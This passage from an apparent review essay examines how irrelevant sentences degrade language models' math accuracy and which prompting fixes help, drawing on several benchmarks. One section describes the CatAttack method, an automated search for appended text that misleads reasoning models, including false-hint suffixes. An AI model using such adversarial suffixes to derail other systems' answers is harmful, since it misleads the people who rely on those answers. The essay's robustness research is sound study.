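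Weston and Sukhbaatar found the opposite on a different kind of task. They asked Llama-2-70B-chat trivia questions that included the user's opinion, such as a wrong guess. The opinions reduced accuracy from 82.0 to 62.8 percent. Rewriting the questions without them raised it to 80.3 percent, recovering 91 percent of the lost accuracy. Accuracy was only 74.5 percent when the model could also see the original text, and 71.7 percent when it was instead instructed to answer without bias.

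The difference probably arises because a trivia question never depends on the user's guess, so removing the guess loses no needed information, while leaving it in can still influence the model. In a math problem, any statement might be needed. To choose between deletion and notes, a user would have to know which kind of text they had, but would not have to identify the distractor.

How often filters make mistakes depends on the model. GPT-3.5-Turbo named the true distractor in 78.9 percent of the GSMIR problems, found no irrelevant information in 18.9 percent, and wrongly named something else in 2.2 percent. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the method rarely removes information the solution needs. The model still solved roughly half of the problems in which it missed the distractor. All of these problems contain a distractor, though, and filtering is probably most likely to delete a useful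 clause when that clause looks odd.

All three methods use prompts written without knowledge of the distractor. They take more computation than a one-sentence instruction but less than self-consistency. Weston and Sukhbaatar's method needs one extra call to the model, but that call has to reproduce every relevant part of the text, which takes a lot of computation for long documents. Weston and Sukhbaatar also noticed that weaker models sometimes cut off a long passage while copying it. Analysis-to-filtration prompting adds two calls, and I3C adds one for every suspect statement. I3C still took only between a quarter and half as long as self-consistency with ten samples, and was about as accurate.

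All three studies mainly report average accuracies, so it is unclear whether filtering fixes the weakness that remained in GSM-IC, where a model could handle most distractors for a given problem and still fail on a few.

### Did newer models make the instruction useless?

In Jiang and colleagues' tests of GPT-3.5-Turbo and its 16k version, the instruction that had helped code-davinci-002 reduced accuracy in seven of eight comparisons. In the worst case, accuracy fell from 55.2 to 43.6 percent. These results don't necessarily mean that the instruction helps older models and hurts newer ones.

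On GSM-IC, however, Wu and colleagues gave GPT-3.5-Turbo a nearly identical instruction, and its accuracy rose by 2.2 and 2.4 points. The two studies' results probably differ more because of the distractors than because of the model's age. GSM-IC's distractors are often easy to recognize as irrelevant, while GSMIR's are closely tied to the story. Jiang and colleagues speculate that a model told to ignore irrelevant information, without first analyzing it, also discards context it needs. They did not check this against the model's written solutions.

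Their prompts may have contributed too. Those with worked examples already included several GSM-IC problems, so they dealt with distractors even before the instruction was added. The instruction's effect was also erratic. When the prompt only asked for step-by-step reasoning, adding the instruction raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's accuracy from 52.0 to 58.9 percent but lowered the 16k version's from 52.4 to 45.8 percent.

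Farajtabar's reply to the OpenAI researcher fits this pattern fairly well, since a sentence that helped with simple distractors failed with subtler ones. But the filtering prompt recovered most of the loss on those same subtler distractors without a separate explanation for each kind.

Another of Jiang and colleagues' results helps explain why. They looked at 538 cases in which GPT-3.5-Turbo-16k solved a problem with a chain of thought but failed when the same problem included a distractor. In 378 of these (70 percent), the model correctly named the irrelevant information when a prompt asked for it. So in most cases the model could recognize the distractor but did not use that ability while solving the problem. This supports the OpenAI researcher's view of what the model could do, but also means the most obvious prompt was not the right one.

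### Cats and reasoning models

The models in these experiments are several generations old. Reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before answering, are much harder to mislead with an irrelevant sentence. Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025), in *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, looked for sentences that would still mislead them.

A procedure called CatAttack automated the search for distracting additions to math problems. One model proposed additions, a second (DeepSeek V3, which is cheaper to run than a reasoning model) tried to solve the altered problem, and a third checked the answer. Within 20 rounds, V3 gave wrong answers to altered versions of 574 of the 1,618 problems it had originally solved. Of these 574 altered problems, 114 also misled DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. But when people reviewed the successful attacks on R1, only 60 percent of the altered problems still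 had the same meaning as the originals, so the rest were not fair tests of distraction.

The group then tested three texts that can be added after any problem: advice to save at least 20 percent of one's earnings, the fact that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?" On 225 problems, R1's error rate was 1.5 percent without these texts and 4.5 percent with them, counting a problem as failed if any of the three misled the model.

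This combined figure gives R1 three chances to fail. On its own, the question about 175 doubled R1's error rate, and the savings advice multiplied it by 1.7. The fact about cats made no difference to R1, although the paper's abstract describes it as more than doubling the chance of a wrong answer. The question about 175 is also more of a false hint than an irrelevant remark. In one response, R1 could not find a consistent solution to a geometry problem and settled on 175 because the problem had suggested it. Weston and Sukhbaatar's rewriting prompt was designed for this kind of suggestion, and in tests on an older model it worked well against users' guesses.

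In the March 2025 version of their paper, Rajeev and colleagues call for better defenses but do not test a prompt as one. A prompt had little accuracy to recover on these problems. Three points is about seven of the 225 problems, too few to measure a recovery reliably. The added sentences had a larger effect on response length, making 16 percent of R1's responses more than twice as long.

### The car wash question

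A better test for 2026 models came from a Mastodon post. Someone wants to get their car washed 50 meters away and asks whether to walk or drive. The answer is to drive, because the car has to be there. The user who posted the question tried it on four chatbots, and all recommended walking.

The distance is a distractor in the sense used here, because changing it from 50 to 100 meters does not change the answer. But unlike the kiwi problem, this question leaves out a fact that a model has to supply to answer it, and deleting the distance would not provide that fact.

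The distance nevertheless draws models to the wrong answer. *The Model Says Walk* (2026) compares the probabilities that seven models assign to "walk" and "drive" as an immediate final answer. Six of the models preferred "walk" in all six wordings of the question, with average odds ranging from about 9 to 1 to about a million to 1. Hiding the distance moved all seven toward "drive". The purpose of the trip also had an effect, since models favored walking less strongly than they did for a trip to a coffee shop, but it wasn't enough to outweigh a short distance. A small change to the prompt could plausibly reverse odds of 9 to 1, but odds of a million to 1 would be much harder to reverse.

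Jo (2026), in *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*, tested which changes work. Jo asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 the question, with a distance of 100 meters, 20 times under each of six prompts.

| Prompt | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Question only | 0 |
| Role of an expert adviser | 0 |
| Role and facts about the user and the car | 6 |
| Role and four-step reasoning | 17 |
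| Role, four-step reasoning and facts | 19 |
| All of these and further background notes | 20 |

The four steps were Situation, Task, Action and Result, a format people use to answer job interview questions. The facts included the car's model and that it was parked in the driveway. Supplying them helped much less than making the language model write down what it was trying to accomplish. In all 17 successes with the four steps alone, the model described the task as getting the car to the car wash. In the three failures, it described the task in terms of the person.

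The four-step prompt mentions neither cars nor distances, so it passes the test of being written without knowledge of the distractor. It recovered most of the loss, with a modest 69 percent increase in typical response time over the bare question. Whether it passes the other two tests is unknown. Jo used only one question, so consistency across variants can't be measured. Jo also didn't include a version in which walking was correct, for example because the car was already at the car wash, so the prompt might simply favor driving.

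*Would You Walk to the Car Wash?* (Wu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) covers a wider variety of problems than Jo's study. Its benchmark, SaliTrap, has 1,145 requests that cannot work as described, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon or refueling a battery-electric car at a gas station. Each includes numbers that suggest a calculation. Of the 12 models tested, Claude Opus 4.7 did best, avoiding the trap in 54.8 percent of cases, and eight models avoided it in less than 30 percent. These results overstate how often models fail in ordinary use, because the researchers selected and rewrote the requests until a strong model got them wrong.

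Wu and colleagues then tried three short additions to the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the user's message) on two of the models. One told the model to check first whether the task was feasible, another required an explicit verdict on feasibility before continuing, and a third warned that the request might contain an impossible premise. All three substantially increased the share of traps the models avoided. The open-ended check worked best and the required verdict worst. They suggest that the verdict sometimes became a formality that didn't affect the rest of the answer.

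They also re-examined cases in which a model had noticed the trap but complied with the request anyway. When they asked four models about the underlying fact without the surrounding task, the models answered correctly in more than 90 percent of these cases. As with the distractors in GSMIR, the models mostly had the relevant knowledge but failed to apply it.

This is good evidence that a general sentence can help 2026 models with many different problems. But every request in SaliTrap contains a trap, so the experiment does not measure how often the same sentence would make a model reject a reasonable request.

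A prompt that works alone may also stop working inside a longer prompt. In a follow-up study, *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*, Jo (2026) tested the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6 on the car wash problem. With the short four-step prompt, the model answered correctly in all 100 trials. Jo also tested the same four steps within the system prompt of more than 60 lines used by InterviewMate, Jo's program for coaching people during job interviews. With that prompt, the model was right in 0 of 20 trials with one user profile and 6 of 20 with another.

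Jo attributes the failure to instructions such as "Lead with specifics", which encourage the model to answer before reasoning. One response from a separate trial fits this explanation. It began with "Walk", worked through the four steps, noted that the car had to be there, and ended by recommending driving. But the long prompt also included an instruction to answer in 30 to 60 words, which leaves little room for four steps of reasoning, and Jo did not remove the instructions one at a time to find which was responsible. The follow-up also did not test Sonnet 4.6 with the question alone, so it is unclear how much the four steps contributed to the perfect score. Jo's settings also turned off the model's option to reason at length before answering.

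## Why did worked examples not rescue models on GSM-NoOp?

Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple tried a different fix, changing the worked examples in the prompt. They replaced the eight standard GSM8K examples in two ways, reran GSM-NoOp, and reported results for four models. Neither change helped two of the models, but one change raised the other two far above their scores on problems without distractors.

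### Two new sets of examples

In NoOp-Symb, the prompt contains eight solved versions of the question the model has to answer. These come from GSM-Symbolic, so they have different numbers and no distractor. In NoOp-NoOp, the eight examples are different questions picked at random from GSM-NoOp, each with a distractor that the correct answer doesn't use. The invented prompts below show two of the eight examples for each test, followed by the kiwi problem.

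| Part of the prompt | NoOp-Symb | NoOp-NoOp |
|---|---|---|
| First example | Ana picks 20 plums on Friday and 31 on Saturday. On Sunday she picks twice as many as on Friday. How many plums does she have? Solution: On Sunday she picks 2 × 20 = 40. In total she has 20 + 31 + 40 = 91. | A baker fills 6 boxes with 12 rolls each. Four of the rolls are darker than the rest. How many rolls are there? Solution: There are 6 × 12 = 72. |
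| Second example | Raj picks 35 pears on Friday and 12 on Saturday. On Sunday he picks twice as many as on Friday. How many pears does he have? Solution: On Sunday he picks 2 × 35 = 70. In total he has 35 + 12 + 70 = 117. | Nora buys 3 notebooks at $4 each. Last year they cost $1 less. How much does she pay? Solution: She pays 3 × $4 = $12. |
| Test problem | Oliver's kiwis, five of them smaller than average | Oliver's kiwis, five of them smaller than average |

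Mirzadeh and colleagues expected NoOp-Symb to make the task easier because the examples show every step of the solution and, in their view, make it clear that the extra information is irrelevant.

| Model | GSM-Symbolic, standard examples | GSM-NoOp, standard examples | NoOp-Symb | NoOp-NoOp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-medium | 82.5 | 29.4 | 30.2 | 22.6 |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct | 74.6 | 18.6 | 19.6 | 19.2 |
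| Gemma-2B | 8.2 | 4.7 | 48.3 | 3.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 41.1 | 16.2 | 62.5 | 14.5 |

Phi-3-medium and Llama-3-8B recovered less than 2 percent of the accuracy they lost to the distractor when the prompt included eight worked solutions to the same question. Their gains of 0.8 and 1.0 points were much smaller than the standard deviation of about 4 points across sets of 100 problems.

Examples with distractors did no better. Llama-3-8B's score hardly moved, and Phi-3-medium's fell by 6.8 points. That drop is almost a quarter of the model's correct answers, though the paper calls it a slight decrease. It is probably not due to chance. The standard deviation describes single sets of 100 problems, but the group ran its main tests on 50 such sets, and an average over 50 sets varies much less.

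The two weaker models, Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B, behaved quite differently. Given eight versions of the same question as examples, Gemma-2B solved 48.3 percent of the distracting problems, about six times its score on problems without distractors when given the standard examples. Mistral-7B reached 62.5 percent, more than double the score of Phi-3-medium, which does much better on ordinary problems. Mirzadeh and colleagues call this result very notable but do not explain it.

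### A model can pass NoOp-Symb by copying

The weak models probably copied the steps in the worked examples. Gemma-2B usually can't work out how to solve a problem like Oliver's, but after seeing eight worked versions, it can take the steps from Ana's plums (double Friday's number, then add the three days), put in Oliver's numbers, and get 190. The five small kiwis don't enter the calculation because the copied steps have no place for them.

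If so, the high scores are little evidence that these models can tell relevant information from irrelevant. Suppose the last problem said that five of Sunday's kiwis were rotten and Oliver threw them away. Given the same eight examples, the copying model would still answer 190, which would now be wrong. This test would distinguish models that copy the examples from models that judge whether a detail matters, but nobody has published it.

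The same thought experiment weakens the Apple team's view of what the examples make clear. Eight problems without an extra clause can't show that the clause in the ninth is irrelevant, because the same eight could also come before a clause that matters. They might even suggest that the clause matters, since a reader who has seen eight nearly identical problems could reasonably suspect that an addition to the ninth is the point of the exercise.

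The team still has a fair argument. With eight solutions to the same question in the prompt, the model doesn't need to plan the calculation or work out what "twice as many as on Friday" refers to. It only has to decide whether the small kiwis count toward the total, which should be easy for a solver who understands the problem. Yet Phi-3-medium failed about 70 percent of the time, and it's hard to attribute that to a confusing prompt.

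But the result does not show how much harm the distractor did under the new prompt. Measuring that would take another run with the same eight examples and test problems without distractors. If Mistral-7B solved 95 percent of those problems, the distractor would still be lowering its NoOp-Symb score by more than 30 points, but if it solved 63 percent, the distractor would be making almost no difference. Without this comparison, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from solving the problems better overall and how much came from handling the distractor better.

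NoOp-NoOp is the better test of whether a model can learn from examples to ignore distractors, because its examples contain distractors. None of the four models improved by even one point. Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B, which gained a lot from NoOp-Symb, each lost between one and two points.

### Do stronger models ignore the examples?

Copying explains the two weak models' results, but it does not explain why Phi-3-medium and Llama-3-8B did not also copy, when copying would have more than doubled their scores.

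One possible reason is that capable models make little use of worked examples. *Revisiting Chain-of-Thought Prompting* (Cheng, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on GSM8K and on MATH, a harder set of competition problems. For recent models such as Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, eight examples gave about the same accuracy as none, or lower. Replacing half the words in the examples with "XXX" made little difference in most settings, and the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model sometimes did slightly better with the damaged examples. The examples mainly showed the models how to present the final answer. Older and weaker models, such as Llama-2-7B, were more accurate with examples, apparently because the examples contained steps that these models struggled to produce themselves.

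This matches the split in the Apple results, though not perfectly. Cheng and colleagues group Llama-3-8B with the older models in their study. They also used ordinary problems, and their examples were not other versions of the test question.

Training may matter too. Phi-3-medium and Llama-3-8B-instruct were instruction-tuned, meaning they were trained further on requests and good responses. Gemma-2B and Mistral-7B were base models, which had only learned to continue text. *Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) compared the two types on examples with reversed labels, such as favorable reviews labeled "negative". Instruction-tuned models were worse than base models at following the reversed labels and relied more on what the labels normally mean.

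By analogy, an instruction-tuned model might keep subtracting when a problem includes a phrase like "but five of them", while a base model might follow the examples. This would fit the results on NoOp-Symb but not those on NoOp-NoOp, where the base models did not follow the examples even though the examples directly contradicted the habit of subtracting.

The Apple paper's table lists identical scores for the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3-8B on four sets of problems, including GSM-NoOp, even though their GSM8K scores differ by 20 points. One set of results may appear twice by mistake, so the table cannot settle the question.

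Another possible explanation, which doesn't assume any difference in attention or training, is that models use an example mainly for the steps they can't produce themselves. Phi-3-medium can already add up three days of fruit, so the example about Ana's plums adds nothing new. It makes its mistake on the remark about size, and none of the examples contains such a remark.

### Can a nearly identical example mislead?

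The closest available comparison is *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025), which uses much harder problems. Graduate students wrote two altered versions of each of 279 problems from the most difficult level of MATH. The original method still works on the simple version, usually with different numbers, but a small change in wording makes it fail on the hard version.

In one original problem, ten people sit around a table, three are chosen at random, and the task is to find the probability that the three sit in consecutive seats. There are 120 ways to choose three people, and in 10 of them the three sit consecutively, so the probability is 1/12. In the hard version, the three give presentations in a particular order, and the first presenter must sit next to the second and the second next to the third. The second presenter must therefore sit in the middle, which is true of only a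 third of the possible orders, so the probability is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2024, treated the new condition as equivalent to the old one and answered 1/12.

That error occurred when the prompt contained no example. Huang and colleagues then showed 18 models the original problem and its solution before each altered version. The table gives the results for three of the models.

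| Model | Simple version, no example | Simple version, original shown | Hard version, no example | Hard version, original shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 62.0 | 77.1 | 39.4 | 43.0 |
| o1-mini | 95.0 | 95.0 | 78.5 | 78.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 31.5 | 36.6 | 10.0 | 10.8 |

According to the paper's abstract, showing models the original problem amplifies their tendency to apply a familiar method where it doesn't belong. But overall accuracy on the hard versions rose for 12 models, stayed the same for three and fell for three.

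The warning is based on results for individual problems. With the original problem as an example in the prompt, GPT-4o solved 41 hard problems it had previously got wrong, but failed on 31 it had previously solved. For o1-mini, both numbers were 24. Huang and colleagues attribute the new failures to the example, but some were probably due to chance, because models do not always give the same answer twice. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, solved the seating problem in 10 of 20 attempts. Still, the results are reasonable evidence that a closely matching example can help a model with one problem and mislead it on another.

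The simple versions are the closer parallel to GSM-NoOp, because adding a distractor also leaves the original method intact. Showing the original problem helped 17 of the 18 models on these versions, and the exception, o1-mini, already solved 95 percent. The examples helped because they closely matched the problems. When GPT-4o was given a random problem from the same branch of mathematics instead, it solved 63.1 percent of the simple versions, barely more than with no example.

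So instruction-tuned models don't generally ignore a nearly identical example. GPT-4o benefited from one on problems that were hard for it, as did Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a close relative of one of the models that gained nothing in NoOp-Symb. This favors the explanation that models use examples for steps they are missing. These gains also make *MATH-Perturb* weak support for the view that the examples in NoOp-Symb misled models, especially since few of its simple versions added anything that a model had to ignore.

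### Why did an example help on GSM-IC?

Shi and colleagues had found in 2023 that a worked example with a distractor helps modestly. In their example, Elsa has 5 apples, Anna has 2 more than Elsa, and Liz has 4 peaches. The question is how many apples Elsa and Anna have together, and the solution reaches 12 without mentioning Liz. Adding this example recovered about a fifth of the accuracy that code-davinci-002 had lost to distractors. A similar recovery would have raised Phi-3-medium's accuracy on GSM-NoOp by about 10 points, so the Apple team would have noticed it.

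The distracting example also helped with other prompting methods. It raised accuracy from 77.5 to 80.7 percent when the model first split the problem into smaller questions, and from 54.4 to 62.2 percent when the model wrote its solution as a program. The example did little harm on other problem sets. With chain-of-thought prompting, accuracy fell by one point on ordinary GSM8K problems and rose by 1.5 points on SVAMP, another set of arithmetic problems.

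The two studies differ most obviously in their distractors. One GSM-IC problem is to find how many more tickets Jeanne needs for three fairground rides. Its distractor might be the shoe size of someone named Ada, or the number of kilometers Jeanne's neighbor rides to the bus station every day. Shi and colleagues count the neighbor's ride as on topic, but kilometers have nothing to do with tickets. In the kiwi problem, the five small kiwis are among the things to be counted, and the remark about their size looks like a correction to the total.

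A distractor's relatedness to the problem can't by itself explain why worked examples failed on GSM-NoOp. On GSM-IC, examples didn't consistently help more when the distractor was off topic and so easier to dismiss. With a chain of thought, the example raised accuracy by 7.1 points when the distractor was on topic and by only 2.0 points when it was off topic, though the on-topic problems had more room for improvement. When the prompt broke problems into smaller questions, the off-topic problems gained more.

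How much the distractors resemble each other may matter more. Every distractor in GSM-IC is a separate sentence placed just before the question, and many of them introduce a person the problem does not need. Liz and her peaches fit this pattern, so one example can teach a model where to look and what to skip. The three published GSM-NoOp distractors share no such pattern. One is the second half of a sentence about Sunday's harvest, and the other two are conditions inside the question, about last year's prices and a planned donation. A model shown eight assorted examples would have to learn that the distractors' common feature is that they don't change the quantity asked for. This explanation is close to Farajtabar's point that complex distractions need more context, though it rests on only three published problems.

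The models also differ. Shi and colleagues tested the worked example containing distracting information only on code-davinci-002, not on the instruction-tuned text-davinci-003. If instruction-tuned models do learn less from examples that go against their usual behavior, the 2023 result may not carry over to Phi-3-medium or Llama-3-8B. Size could also matter, since the largest of the four models in the Apple test has 14 billion parameters. And some GSM-NoOp clauses may be ambiguous, as *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* later argued, so a model could learn to ignore irrelevant information and still use a clause that the benchmark counts as irrelevant.

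### The fix that Apple did not test

Mirzadeh and colleagues conclude that examples cannot easily fix the failure. The evidence is good for Phi-3-medium and Llama-3-8B with eight examples of these two kinds, but too weak to support a claim about language models in general. The paper reports these results for only four of its 25 models, and OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1-preview are not among them. Two of the four improved greatly on NoOp-Symb, though probably by copying.

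The group also changed only where the examples came from, not how they were written. Długosz and colleagues found that the writing can matter. They reworded the opening line and the eight solutions in four ways for the eight models whose scores had changed significantly on GSM-Symbolic. For five of those models, the change was no longer significant with any of the four wordings. This does not prove that the change had vanished, or that the same rewording would help with distractors. But one of the formats would be an obvious candidate for GSM-NoOp. Its solutions begin by listing the relevant quantities under "Given" and restating the goal under "To find", so a model that imitates them has to decide what is relevant before it calculates.

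A worked example could also give the reason for ignoring a detail. Ana's solution, for instance, might include a line noting that the size of a plum does not affect how many plums there are. The filtering prompt that recovered most of the loss on GSMIR used examples of roughly this kind.

The most important omission from both new tests is a warning about irrelevant information. They kept the opening line of the main runs, which has no such warning, so they also did not test the OpenAI researcher's prediction. Shi and colleagues had already found that telling code-davinci-002 to "solve grade school math problems" made no significant difference, and that results improved only when they added a sentence about ignoring irrelevant information. With a chain of thought, that sentence helped slightly more than a worked example with a distractor did, so the failure of examples on GSM-NoOp does not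 imply that a warning would have failed too.

The Apple team cited this work and ran nearly 500 evaluations. Testing the one-sentence warning on the same four models would have taken four more. The result is hard to guess, because the warning helped on GSM-IC but mostly lowered accuracy on GSMIR, whose distractors are more like the remark about small kiwis.

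## Does the context needed grow exponentially with the distraction?

A fix that fails with eight worked examples might work with eighty or eight thousand. Farajtabar allowed for this in his reply to the OpenAI researcher, but suggested that the amount of context would have to grow exponentially as distractions became more complex. No study appears to have measured this growth, though several have measured something close to it.

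### A precise version of the claim

Let k be the complexity of the distraction, and let N(k) be the smallest number of worked examples a model needs to reach a fixed target, such as 95 percent of problems correct. The claim is that N(k) grows like b^k for some number b greater than 1, so each step up in complexity multiplies the number of examples by the same factor.

Suppose a model needs 8 examples when k is 1. If each increase of 1 in k doubles the requirement, the model needs 4,096 examples when k is 10. If each increase adds 8 examples, it needs 80. If the requirement grows with the square of k, which is steep but not exponential, it needs 800.

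Farajtabar's reported remark doesn't define complexity, and k could stand for at least three things:

- the number of distractors in one problem
- the number of different kinds of distractor that the model has to deal with across many problems
- the number of reasoning steps in the solution, if distractors do more harm in longer problems

None of these fully captures what makes GSM-NoOp hard. The kiwi problem has one distractor and a short solution, but so do many GSM-IC problems that the same models would probably find easier. How closely a distractor resembles relevant information also matters, but is harder to quantify.

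The growth rate also depends on whether context is measured in examples or tokens. Worked examples get longer as problems get harder, so the number of tokens can grow faster than the number of examples. A sentence of instruction may also replace many examples, so a claim about context in general would have to hold for the shortest prompt that works, whatever it contains.

### When would growth be exponential?

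The number of examples a prompt needs would grow exponentially if a model could handle only combinations of distractors it has seen. Ten kinds of distractor, each present or absent, make 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, so the prompt would need 1,024 examples. An eleventh kind would double that to 2,048. But a model that learns a separate rule for each kind, such as "sizes don't affect counts", needs only ten examples, and an eleventh kind adds one more.

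We can't tell from falling accuracy which of these models is right. Suppose a language model ignores each distractor with a probability of 0.95, independently of the others, and solves the problem if it ignores them all. Its accuracy is 95 percent with one distractor, but 0.95^10, or about 60 percent, with ten. Call the chance that it fails to ignore a given distractor its slip rate. Although accuracy falls exponentially with the number of distractors, the model only has to cut its slip rate roughly tenfold, from 5 percent to about 0.5 percent, to get back to 95 percent accuracy with ten distractors.

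The number of examples a model needs depends on how quickly examples reduce its slip rate. The table shows how many it would need to stay at 95 percent accuracy, assuming that 8 examples give a slip rate of 5 percent.

| Effect of more examples on the slip rate | 1 distractor | 10 distractors | 20 distractors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halves with every 8 further examples | 8 | 35 | 43 |
| Halves whenever the number of examples doubles | 8 | 79 | 157 |
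| Falls in proportion to 1/log N | 8 | about 670 million | more than 400 quadrillion |

Only the last row shows exponential growth. An experiment supporting Farajtabar's claim would therefore have to vary the number of examples and find that the benefit of each additional example shrinks very quickly. Showing only that accuracy falls as distractors are added would not be enough.

### Easier examples for harder problems

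Mirzadeh and colleagues came closest to testing this in their paper, but the clauses they added affected the answer. GSM-P1 adds one of these clauses to each GSM-Symbolic problem, and GSM-P2 adds two. In the hotel phone problem, GSM-P1 includes the third price per minute, and GSM-P2 also includes the discount.

The group put GSM-P1 problems among the worked examples and tested models on GSM-P2. Accuracy was no better than with the standard GSM8K examples. They also fine-tuned Phi-3.5, a small Microsoft model, on 10,000 GSM-P1 problems made from 50 templates that did not appear in the test. This slightly improved its accuracy on GSM-P1 but lowered it on GSM-P2.

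They conclude that more training data is unlikely to improve reasoning, though they say the question needs further research. One small model and one size of training set are limited evidence for that conclusion. The 50 templates also provide little variety, however many problems they generate. A model could learn the 50 solution patterns without learning how to handle extra clauses in general.

The result also doesn't carry over easily to distractors. Every added clause in GSM-P1 changes the answer, so its examples teach a model to use added information, whereas the kiwi problem requires the model to ignore it.

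Mirzadeh and colleagues also found that accuracy fell at an increasing rate as they added clauses, which sounds more like Farajtabar's claim. Gemma-2-9B-it solved 84.4 percent of problems with one clause removed, 79.1 percent of the standard ones, 68.1 percent of GSM-P1 and 41.8 percent of GSM-P2. At each successive step, it lost 6, 14 and 39 percent of its remaining correct answers. These three percentages would have been equal if every clause had the same chance of causing an error, so something about the harder problems made each additional clause more likely to cause one.

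This acceleration may be due more to the clauses than to the model. The group points out that an extra clause doesn't always add exactly one step, and a discount that applies only above $10 is arguably harder than another price. The acceleration also didn't occur in every model, since o1-preview did about equally well at all four levels. All of these figures come from prompts with eight examples, so they show how accuracy changes with k but not how many examples would have restored it.

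### What happens as distractors accumulate?

*How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is a better source on the number of distractors. It introduces a benchmark called GSM-DC, in which a program generates each problem as a network of quantities, some of which lead to the answer. The program then adds quantities that depend on the relevant ones but contribute nothing to the solution.

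In one GSM-DC problem, the Arts Campus has three T&T Supermarkets. The Science Park has one more Zion Market than that, which makes four, and the Arts Campus has four times as many Meat Markets as the Science Park has Zion Markets. The question is how many Meat Markets the Arts Campus has, and the answer is 4 × 4 = 16. (To keep numbers small, GSM-DC records only the remainder after division by 5, which is 1.) One distractor gives the number of supermarkets on another campus. Another defines the number of Seafood Supermarkets as the sum of the three quantities in the solution, so computing it looks like a natural next step.

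The researchers tested six models on problems with 1 to 15 distractors and 2 to 5 reasoning steps, using 100 problems for each combination. Every prompt contained five worked examples and background notes that spelled out relevant dependencies. On five-step problems, Grok-3-Beta's score fell from 43 percent with 1 distractor to 19 percent with 15, and GPT-4.1's fell from 26 to 2 percent.

These scores are stricter than ordinary accuracy because a solution counts only if every equation in it is correct and uses quantities the model has already defined. The share of correct final answers stayed relatively high, which Yang and colleagues attribute to the strict format that models learned from the examples. So GPT-4.1's score of 2 percent does not mean that 98 percent of its final answers were wrong.

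The drops are compatible with a roughly constant slip rate. Grok-3-Beta would fall from 43 to 19 percent over 14 additional distractors if each one eliminated about 6 percent of its remaining correct solutions. For GPT-4.1, the figure is about 17 percent. This calculation uses only the two ends of each curve, so it doesn't show that the slip rate was constant, but the drops can be explained without an exponential increase in the context needed.

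Yang and colleagues instead find that the error rate roughly follows a power law, m^δ, where m is the number of distractors and δ measures sensitivity to them. For Grok-3-Beta, δ rises from about 0.11 on two-step problems to 0.49 on five-step problems. Doubling the number of distractors would then multiply the error rate by 1.08 on two-step problems and by 1.40 on five-step problems.

A power law with an exponent below 1 grows much more slowly than an exponential. But the fit for five-step problems can't hold over the whole range. Grok-3-Beta's error rate was already 57 percent with one distractor, and an exponent of 0.49 would take it above 200 percent with fifteen. The two endpoints alone imply an exponent of about 0.13. It is safer to conclude only that distractors do more harm when the solution is longer. If so, two of the possible meanings of k, the number of distractors and the length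 of the solution, interact, and an experiment that varied only one of them could miss the steepest part of the growth.

Yang and colleagues also trained a small Llama model on GSM-DC. On problems with few distractors, the model scored 78.4 percent when trained only on problems with many distractors, 74.7 percent when trained on a mixture, and 67.2 percent when trained on problems with few. If each level of distraction needed its own examples, training on problems with few distractors should have worked best. The result suggests that a model may not have to see every combination, though it is evidence about training rather than prompting.

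Other work suggests the number of distractors is a poor measure of complexity. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), a model had to find a number in a text with 50 distracting sentences. The researchers varied how many of the 50 closely resembled the sentence containing the answer. Accuracy fell steeply with the first few lookalikes and then leveled off. *The First Drop of Ink* (2026) reports a similar curve for a small Qwen model that answered factual questions from long texts. As the share of hard distractors rose from zero to 80 percent, its accuracy fell from 87.0 to 62.5 percent, and more than half of that loss occurred by the time the share reached 10 percent.

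If the same pattern holds for distracting word problems, a prompt that works with three good distractors may also work with thirty, and N(k) would flatten out. But the pattern may not hold, because finding a fact in a text is a different task from deciding which facts belong in a calculation.

### An exponential cost, but for attempts

The clearest exponential result comes from *GSM-∞* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which generates arithmetic problems of unlimited length from similar networks of quantities. *GSM-∞* measures a problem's complexity by the number of operations in its solution. As this number rises, accuracy follows an S-shaped curve, staying near 100 percent at first, then falling sharply, then leveling off near zero.

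The researchers summarized each curve by the area under it, which is larger when a model can handle more operations. They let two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, attempt each problem many times and scored the best attempt. Each doubling of the number of attempts added about the same amount to the area. The number of attempts needed therefore grows exponentially with the complexity a model can handle, roughly as b^k.

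One reason to expect exponential growth is that the chance of getting every operation right falls exponentially with the number of operations. If a model gets each operation right with a probability of 0.9, a 20-operation solution is entirely correct about 12 percent of the time, so the model needs about eight attempts on average. For 40 operations, it needs about 68. Each attempt starts from scratch, so failed attempts don't make later ones more likely to succeed.

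Worked examples are different because they can raise the 0.9 itself. In the same illustration, raising it to 0.95 would make 40 operations about as easy as 20 were before. The result is therefore about how much computation is needed, not how much context. The problems in this experiment also had no distractors, although Zhou and colleagues used distractors in other tests. Accuracy also varies widely between models. On the hardest type of problem in their leaderboard, GPT-4o fell below 50 percent accuracy at 18 operations, while DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, did so only at 100.

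### Do more examples help with harder problems?

*MathGAP* (Opedal, Shirakami et al., 2025) varied the complexity of problems and the examples in the prompt. It describes each solution as a tree, with the problem's facts as leaves and the answer as the root. Depth is the number of steps from the answer to the farthest fact, and width is the number of facts. The paper compared a prompt without examples to prompts with 12 examples (five for the most complex type of problem). The examples were either one-step problems, a range of problems simpler than the test problem, or problems exactly as complex as it.

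Accuracy generally fell as the trees grew, and no set of examples consistently prevented this. When the problems got deeper but stayed simple in structure, only one of five models, GPT-3.5 Turbo, always benefited from examples. Llama-3-8B did much worse with examples that matched the test problem's complexity, often failing to answer the final question. A range of examples usually worked better than one-step examples alone.

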